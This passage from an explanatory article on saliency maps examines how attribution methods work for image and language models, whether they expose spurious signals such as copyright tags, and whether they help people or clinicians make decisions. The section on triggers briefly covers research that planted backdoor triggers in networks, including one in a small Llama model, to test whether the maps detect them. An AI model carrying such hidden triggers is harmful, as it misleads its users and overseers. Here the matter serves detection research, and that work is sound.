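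*Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* gives a similar example. A network learned to recognise pacemaker models from X-rays, including two that most cardiologists struggle to tell apart. The saliency map highlighted the clearest difference between them, and people found the distinction easy once someone pointed this difference out.

This works because people can recognise the feature and confirm the distinction without the network, by comparing X-rays of devices whose model they know. The cardiologist doesn't need to know whether the network used the feature's shape or its brightness, though someone who wants to predict how the network will classify a new pacemaker does. A diffuse haze over both lungs is harder to interpret, because the radiologist may see several properties there that could have mattered and have no way to tell which ones did.

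Location alone can also reveal a fault when nothing in the marked region should affect the output. If a diagnosis depends on a hospital's stamp, the network is at fault whether it responds to the stamp's shape or its colour. A map that marks the lungs is much weaker evidence that the network is working properly, since it could be responding to the wrong property of that region.

### Words and fragments of words

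Attribution scores can be hard to interpret for text too. A word keeps much of its meaning from one sentence to the next, but language models work on tokens, which are often only fragments of words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which is split into "O", "str", "ich" and "es". A reader can't interpret a high score for "ich".

The obvious remedy is to add up the scores of a word's fragments, as *DePass* (2025) does. This can change the ranking. If the four fragments of "Ostriches" score 0.1 each and "the" scores 0.2, "Ostriches" totals 0.4 and outranks "the", even though each of its fragments scores lower. The sum has to keep the signs of the scores, because fragments scoring 0.3 and −0.3 should cancel out, and adding their absolute values would make the word look important. Some fragments are meaningful on their own. In the example heat maps in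 *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026), where the tokens follow the structure of Turkish words, high scores fall on parts such as the marker for negation.

Whole words can be the wrong unit too. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Several methods tend to mark "positive" or words near it, which makes the model's correct answer look accidental. The paper's proposed method marks the whole phrase, but the reader still has to work out that "little" reverses the meaning of "positive". Other methods score pairs of tokens to capture interactions like this, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that isolated pairs may not make sense together, and favors longer spans for this reason.

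Zhang and Wang think the ambiguity is much worse for words than for image patches. Their example is the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. If "Socrates" gets a high score, the model may be responding to the name itself, the word's role as the subject of a premise, the pattern of the whole argument, or a capital letter at the start of a sentence. These possibilities have little in common, unlike the shape and texture of an ear.

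Words such as "the" that seem to carry no information also often get high scores, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) discusses how hard it is to tell whether the model or the method is responsible. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) avoids such words by scoring only content words, mainly nouns and verbs.

They tested this on 240 instructions that invited stereotyped answers and included the sentence "You are a woman" or "You are a man". Their method ranked the gender word first or second in over half of cases. TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this gap arises because a method that ranks fewer candidates is more likely to put the right one near the top by chance. In an instruction with 20 tokens, six of them content words, a random ranking of all the tokens has a 10% chance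 of putting the gender word in the top two, compared with 33% for a random ranking of only the content words.

Leaving out function words also has a drawback, since "not" is one of them. Amara and colleagues had two language models judge film reviews and then removed the highest-scoring word from each review. For Gemma-3-4B, removing the word TokenSHAP scored highest shifted the sentiment by 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the best content-word method. For Mistral-7B, the shift was slightly larger with the content-word method, at 0.25 compared with 0.24. They infer that Gemma relies more on words such as "not" and "without". But a separate classifier measured the shift, so the figures show which words carry a review's sentiment, not necessarily which ones Gemma uses.

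In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used a test with a clearer answer. They gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had memorised. One passage placed the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" has used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" has used its memory. The top five scores from Integrated Gradients removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about which source a model had used. Replacing one token at a time typically removed about 20%.

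Integrated Gradients did much better at finding the answer word. When a model had copied its answer from a single contradictory passage, the method typically ranked that word about third. But its scores are a poor guide to whether the model took its answer from the passage. Sun and colleagues also examined 200 cases in which the copied answer was missing from the top five tokens. The high scores had often gone to punctuation and words like "The", to names near the answer, or to question words such as "Who". The comparison may be slightly unfair to Integrated Gradients, because Sun and colleagues approximated its integral with only ten steps.

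Some other highlights in this experiment came from attention, the weights with which a transformer mixes information between positions. Software displays these weights over the input words, but *LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that deeper in the network, the vector at a position may no longer represent the original word.

Token scores are more useful when the question is narrow. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first wrong token in failed answers from small Qwen3 models. They then used a version of LRP for transformers to attribute the difference between that token's logit and the logit of a correct alternative. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, so it did nothing to suppress the comma. In a 4-billion-parameter model,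 its score was clearly negative.

On three of the four benchmarks, the heat map alone revealed a recognisable fault in most of the cases that Tan and colleagues analysed. These cases were favourable ones, because the researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for only about 200 of 926 failures. The results were worse for mathematics, where many errors stayed unexplained. After "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", for example, a model ranked the digit 0 above the correct 1. Every digit in that problem matters, so a list of important tokens does little to locate the fault in the calculation. In the comma example, the reader already knew which word should have mattered and only had to check its score.

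*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences, on the grounds that tokens are ambiguous on their own. A user can understand a sentence that forbids commas, and can reword or delete it to see how the output changes. But a sentence has more properties than a word that could have affected the output, such as its topic and tone, and a single score can't separate them.

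## Using a map to find faults in a model

Developers often use saliency maps to check whether a model gets its answers right for the wrong reason. One common fault is reliance on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task. High test accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same signal. Two early cases made maps look like a good way to find such faults.

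### The wolf and the horse

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained a simple classifier, using features from an early layer of an Inception network, on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations for the same ten photographs, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

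That is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. The two mistakes already suggested that snow was the cause, and anyone can recognise snow in a highlighted patch. There was also no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

Nobody planted the fault in the other case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local patterns in an image. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 82% for the deep network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier. LRP maps for the deep network marked the horse and rider. The maps for the Fisher vector classifier were brightest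 in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse. This famous success of a saliency map therefore concerns a classifier that wasn't a deep network. The deep network tested beside it didn't have the fault, since removing the tag hardly changed its output.

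Such faults are called "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading people's faces. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst exposed Hans in 1911 by having people ask him questions they didn't know the answers to, which Hans then failed. Cutting out the copyright tag is the same kind of test, and the map helped identify what to cut.

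*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to detect dependence on the tag. The image must contain the tag, and the viewer must realise that the tag is irrelevant. Later experiments examined what happens when these conditions are not met.

### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether attribution maps exposed them. They tested four faults: backgrounds spuriously correlated with the label, wrong training labels, random weights, and test images unlike the training data.

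For the spurious background, they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When the trained network was shown skies and bamboo forests with no animal, it labeled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods put a lot of weight on the background. For 13 of them, the SSIM between the attribution map and a mask of the whole background, excluding the animal, was between 0.44 and 0.70. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored below 0.08.

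All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against another mask, which weighted the background by each method's own map of the same scene without the animal. Even an edge detector could score well, because it outlines the bamboo the same way whether or not a dog stands in front of it. The scores would be more informative if compared with those from a network trained on ordinary backgrounds.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also dispute the masks themselves. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, animals alone and both together. A map that marks the dog may therefore be correct, because the model can use either the animal or the background.

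To test whether maps reveal wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the maps for the same photograph from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its wrong label. The SSIM, a measure of image similarity, was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps are unlikely to help anyone find mislabelled images. One reason is that a wrong label has no location in the picture, so a network that has memorised "dog" for a photograph of a bird can still base that answer on the bird. The network also got 6% to 7% of its training images wrong, so it may never have learned many of the false labels, in which case the maps should be similar.

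As in the randomization tests, random weights changed the maps from most kinds of modified backpropagation very little. To test unfamiliar images, the researchers showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, but their rank correlation was almost exactly zero. Anyone comparing these maps by eye could easily miss that they came from the wrong network.

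Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of them with machine-learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each model was ready for sale. The researchers concluded that people relied mainly on the predictions. These were enough to reveal three of the four faulty models, because a model trained on random labels, given random top-layer weights or shown unfamiliar breeds makes obvious mistakes.

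The map mattered most for the fourth model, which had learned to use the background. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its predictions could look fine. The average ratings were:

| Map shown | Healthy model | Model that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have helped a lot here, so the study's conclusion that people fail to identify defective models from attributions is too broad. But with Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the healthy one. The study also had no group without maps, and some people may have noticed without the maps that every beagle stood in a canyon.

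### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The testers in that study saw photographs that contained the spurious signal. A developer might instead receive a model that depends on a hospital's tag without knowing that the tag exists. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation. Their main task was to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups, and they also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of one class: the tag "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

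To confirm that a model had learned to depend on the signal, they defined a spurious score. It uses images $x$ that don't contain the signal and that the model doesn't assign to the signal's class $j$. The tester adds the signal $s$ and records how often the prediction changes to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x+s) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 scans, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. A high score means that the signal is often enough to produce the answer, but the model may still recognise the class without it.

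They then used SSIM to measure three things:

- **Known signal:** how closely the spurious model's map for an image with the signal matches a mask that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** how closely the spurious model's map for an image without the signal matches the normal model's map for the same image. A high value means that the map gives no warning.
- **False alarm:** how closely the normal model's map for an image with the signal matches the spurious model's map for it. A high value means that a healthy model can look faulty. A variant compares the normal model's map with the mask.

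For the hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
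| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when it was there but mostly missed the blur. For stripes, an appendix lists known-signal values of 0.78, 0.68, 0.59 and 0.89, with the methods in the same order. But the same group of appendix tables lists values of 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for blur, which conflict with the values above, so the exact figures for stripes and blur are doubtful.

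The false alarms make a bright tag on a map hard to interpret. On the dog photographs, the gradient map from the normal model matched the tag mask slightly better than the map from the spurious model did, at 0.76 compared with 0.71, so a bright tag there was no evidence that the model used it. A tag has many sharp edges, which many methods highlight anyway, and two mostly dark images can have a high SSIM because their dark areas match.

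Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal an unknown signal. Their numbers support this less strongly than the researchers suggest. They treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so by their own standard, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two models in the case of the tag. But healthy networks trained with different random seeds can also have quite different maps, as with the electrocardiograms described earlier, so a difference doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Developers also usually have no normal model for comparison.

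In the accompanying study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, with or without a warning about possible spurious signals. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings were:

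| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, and only when warned. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was one point lower than for the normal model, which left people undecided. TCAV had an advantage, because somebody must already have thought of the spurious signal to supply it as a concept.

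### Why an image without the signal gives no hint

A small model makes the difficulty with unknown signals precise. Let $b$ be the evidence from the bones in an X-ray, and let $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ be three corner pixels that are 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise. Compare a faulty model $f$ with a healthy model $g$:

$$f = b + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t_1+t_2+t_3-2), \qquad g = b.$$

On a scan with the tag, the ReLU outputs 1 and the tag adds 5 to the output of $f$. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each tag pixel a score of 5/3, so the fault is easy to see. On a scan without the tag, the ReLU is inactive, so the gradient for the three pixels is 0, as are their scores from Integrated Gradients and from SHAP with a black baseline. The maps for $f$ and $g$ are identical, so even a skilled reader could not find the fault from them.

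A different baseline can reveal it. If the baseline contains the tag, Integrated Gradients gives each of the three pixels a score of −5/3 on the clean scan, because the missing tag now counts as evidence against the class. But a developer has to suspect the tag already to choose this baseline. One who doesn't can average the scores over baselines drawn from the training images. If a tenth of those images contain the tag, the average score is −1/6 per pixel, which is visible in this tiny model but would be easy to miss among thousands of noisy scores.

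Zhou and colleagues found the same asymmetry in trained networks. They took photographs of two bird species at a time, assigned the labels at random and altered the images in only one class, using a watermark, blurring, dimming, a colour shift or noise. Since the birds no longer predicted the label, a network could do better than chance on new images only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map for these 70 should put almost all its weight on the area where the alteration could appear.

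SHAP did best of the five methods tested, with 69% of its weight in that area. The area covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that spread its weight evenly would have scored 40%. The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although its absence was the reason for the other answer. Zhou and colleagues note that LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily add a missing one. SHAP may have done better partly because its baselines came from the whole test set, which included altered images. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks, which people are more likely to notice without a map.

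### Triggers and other hard cases

An attribution map may fail to reveal a fault even when the image contains the signal that triggers it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a network to respond to 12 planted triggers. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture, for example, made it answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. They ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained such patches and correlated each map with the patch's position. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector.

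Patches are the easiest triggers for a map to show because they have a definite position. Other triggers in the benchmark changed the style of the whole image, for example by giving it a wood-grain texture, which a heat map cannot show. Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers produce unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. They also warn against treating failure on one benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

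Similar problems occur with text. Zhou and colleagues changed beer reviews so that only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. These articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The choice of method also matters, as the trigger word planted in a small Llama model showed earlier. According to He and colleagues, methods chosen by their trigger-based tests were also better at detecting spurious correlations.

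### Searching many maps at once

A developer who looks at a handful of maps may never see the signal. If a share $p$ of the images contain it, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen images is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If a fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag, a developer who checks maps for ten random horse photographs has an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. For a signal on 1% of images, ten maps give only about a 10% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 300. Casper and colleagues put each patch trigger in one training image out of 3,000, and at that rate a developer would need about 9,000 maps for a 95% chance.

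Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, a way to examine whole datasets. It computes a map for every image in a class and groups similar maps into clusters, so a person can look at each cluster instead of each image. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse maps formed four clusters. One showed horses with riders, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and the remaining two showed the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

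The analysis also revealed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the software filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane images, these strips were usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the software filled the strips strongly affected the output, which confirmed the fault.

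Clustering saliency maps is probably the best way to use them to find unknown faults, because it reveals patterns that would look harmless in a single map. It works only if the spurious signal appears in the dataset and the attribution method marks it. It is useful to split the data by camera, hospital or file format before clustering, since these are common sources of spurious signals that developers can check directly.

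### Correcting the model

Once someone has identified a spurious signal, the remedy can be simple. Ribeiro and colleagues worked with a classifier that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It was 94.0% accurate on its test set but only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of websites, because it relied on features such as headers and authors' names. When the researchers removed many of these features, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test set but rose to 69.0% on the websites.

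They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark which of LIME's highest-ranked words seemed irrelevant, and retrained the classifiers without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifiers did much better on the websites. The workers knew nothing about machine learning and never saw the websites.

Images are harder to correct this way, because a tag consists of many pixels and can appear in different places. Developers can crop the tag out of the training images, or paste it onto images of every class so that it no longer predicts the label. Some researchers instead add a penalty during training when attributions fall on an area that should be irrelevant. That can help, but it rewards the network for low scores there, and a low score doesn't guarantee that the output no longer depends on the area. Developers therefore need to test the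 corrected model on edited images as well as compute a new map.

### Confirming a suspected spurious signal

The steps below assume that a map, a cluster of maps or a colleague's remark has made someone suspect that a hospital tag leads a model to predict "pre-puberty".

1. **Try the attribution method on a known case.** Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on a model trained to depend on a planted feature. If the method misses a planted tag, its silence about the real one means nothing.
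2. **Compute maps for the right images and class.** Use scans that contain the tag, and explain the logit for "pre-puberty", since the map for another class may not show it. Add up the scores over the tag and compare the total with that of a model that can't have learned the tag, such as one trained on another hospital's scans.
3. **Remove the tag.** Paint over it, and over a matching area elsewhere in each scan as a control, and record how much each edit changes the logit.
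4. **Add the tag.** Paste it onto scans without it that the model assigns to other classes, and compute the spurious score. Then paste a scrambled version of the tag in the same place. If this has the same effect, the model may respond to any bright patch in the corner.
5. **Use enough images.** A score of 0.9 from 100 scans has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94. Record the logits too, because a tag can push the model towards an answer without changing the final prediction.
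6. **Measure the damage.** Compare the model's accuracy on pre-puberty scans with and without the tag, preferably using scans from a hospital that doesn't use it.
7. **Correct the model and repeat steps 3 to 6.**

For a signal such as blur, which has no sharp outline, the tester can skip the map and edit the whole background. The combined results of removing and adding a signal have different meanings:

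| Removing the signal lowers the logit | Adding it raises the logit | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the signal, as the Fisher vector classifier used the copyright tag. |
| No | Yes | The signal can produce the answer, but images of the class contain enough other evidence. |
| Yes | No | The model uses the signal only in combination with something else in those images, or the edit removed something besides the signal. |
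| No | No | The map probably raised a false alarm, although a different replacement could still have an effect. |

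## Using a map to make or contest a decision

A developer who sees a suspicious map can edit images and retrain the model, but most people who receive a model's output can do neither. A doctor has to accept or reject a suggested diagnosis, and a loan applicant rejected by a model wants to know what would change the decision.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians called explainability a means of justifying their decisions. Since 2020, studies of about three thousand people have tested whether maps also improve those decisions.

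### Predicting what the model will do

If maps convey how a model works, someone who has studied a few of them should be able to predict the model's answer for a new image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people with technical backgrounds. Each participant predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar training images with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for those training images. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, since it could have revealed the answer.

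People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, wrongly in four of them, so always answering "yes" would have been correct 71% of the time, more than either group scored. The participants didn't know how often the network reported the animal, but they evidently hadn't learned much about the network.

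Participants did worst on the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of mistake, probably for the group with maps. If so, the group without maps scored about 45% and 30%, and almost all of the maps' benefit came from images that the network got wrong. Help matters most on these images, but people with maps still mispredicted more than half of them. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

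The maps also changed what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people with maps mostly named features in a specific part of the picture, such as legs or ears. These made up 84% of their answers, compared with 55% for people without maps, who more often mentioned colour or background. A map can't mark the lighting or contrast of a whole photograph, so it may draw attention away from them even when they matter.

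*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study, with 1,150 people and three tasks. In the first, an Inception network used the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that an untrained person can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any maps. One control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the network. The table gives the average share of correct predictions across rounds.

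| Shown with the study images | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion (hiding one area at a time) | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

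Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, and Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies and wolves, had the lowest score there.

Colin and colleagues suggest that whether a map helps depends on whether people need to know where the network looks or what it uses there. Marking a patch of snow shows that the network uses the background, but marking an ear doesn't show how it tells two species of fox apart. They measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. This fits the earlier examples in which location was or wasn't enough, but there were only three tasks, and some other difference between them could produce the same pattern.

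They also compared how useful the maps were to people with scores from the deletion test. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. A good deletion score may still show that a map reflects the model, but it poorly predicts whether people will learn from the map.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

People who use a model to help make a decision usually have its answer already and need to know whether to believe it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs, each with the label and confidence score from a ResNet-34 classifier, and asked whether the label was right. Every participant also saw a definition of the label and three typical photographs of what it describes.

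Some participants got nothing more. Others got a heat map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. Another group got a heat map from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to the photograph's.

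On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accepting every label above the best confidence threshold gave 80.8% correct decisions. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But the program that ignored the classifier produced a similar gain, so the maps may have helped people find the main object in the picture without giving them any information about the model.

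The results for dog breeds were less encouraging. The confidence threshold alone gave 81.1% accuracy, and people who saw only the confidence score or who saw heat maps did worse. People shown similar training images reached 82.9%. Most participants couldn't tell the breeds apart, so a map over a dog's body gave them little to check the label against.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave equal weight to three kinds of image: photographs the network got right, photographs it got wrong, and photographs altered almost invisibly to fool it.

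| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images were the best aid for ImageNet, but they hurt performance on dogs, because the nearest examples of a wrong breed can look almost exactly like the right one. Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six with similar images averaged 76.7% and the five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, which also favors similar images, though the groups were very small. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful, so the main study includes only the more readable kinds of map.

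In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) removed the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. Their 19 experiments involved 950 people. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions are correct, these rates give an accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. For ImageNet, participants accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

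The paper concludes that explanations make people trust wrong predictions. But the experiment can't show that the maps caused this trust, because no group judged predictions without explanations. The maps did little to help participants tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

In a second task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right 71.2% of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it hadn't, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. For the birds the model got wrong, people could still identify the model's choice 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave people some information about which species the model had chosen, but almost none about whether that choice was right.

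*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the HIVE questionnaires ask for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that such ratings differ greatly from person to person. The paper mainly concerns prototype models, which compare parts of an image with stored patches from training images. The objection applies less to the results above, because choosing one of four heat maps doesn't require a rating.

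People still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would prefer it. Giving up that much accuracy seems unwise given how little the maps helped them catch errors.

### Chest X-rays and clinical decisions

A radiologist can use a map just to decide where to look, but only if it highlights the right place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven attribution methods on ten conditions in a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each condition, and a separate group outlined it again to show how closely experts agree.

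The first measure was the intersection over union of the marked area $A$ and the radiologists' area $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't touch. The second measure, the hit rate, depends only on whether the brightest pixel lies inside the radiologists' outline. The two can give conflicting results, as in one example where the overlap was only 0.078 but the brightest pixel was a hit.

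Grad-CAM on a DenseNet was generally the best combination, but its average overlap was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. The gap with the radiologists was widest for small or complicated shapes and for conditions that appeared in several places on one scan. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation.

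Overlap is low partly because Grad-CAM produces blobs, which can't match the outline of a thin tube. The hit rate is a looser test that counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel lies on the device. Yet for tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, the hit rate was only 35.7%, even though the network's classification was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.969 (the chance that it ranks a scan with a device above one without).

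Saporta and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the network or the attribution method is to blame. The cause matters to someone checking the network, but not to a radiologist who follows the map to find a lesion.

A map that points accurately may not improve decisions either, and few studies measure decisions well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. Adding the map produced about seven more correct readings out of 875, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. The map also always came last, so even this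 small gain could come from seeing the scans a third time.

The favourable results in the review mostly concern opinions. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. But participants in the HIVE experiments tended to believe what they saw even when it was wrong, so high trust ratings are not evidence that a map improves diagnosis.

Jabbour and colleagues tested the dangerous case in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, they first assessed two patients without a model, then six with a model's predictions,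 and then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps for the predictions.

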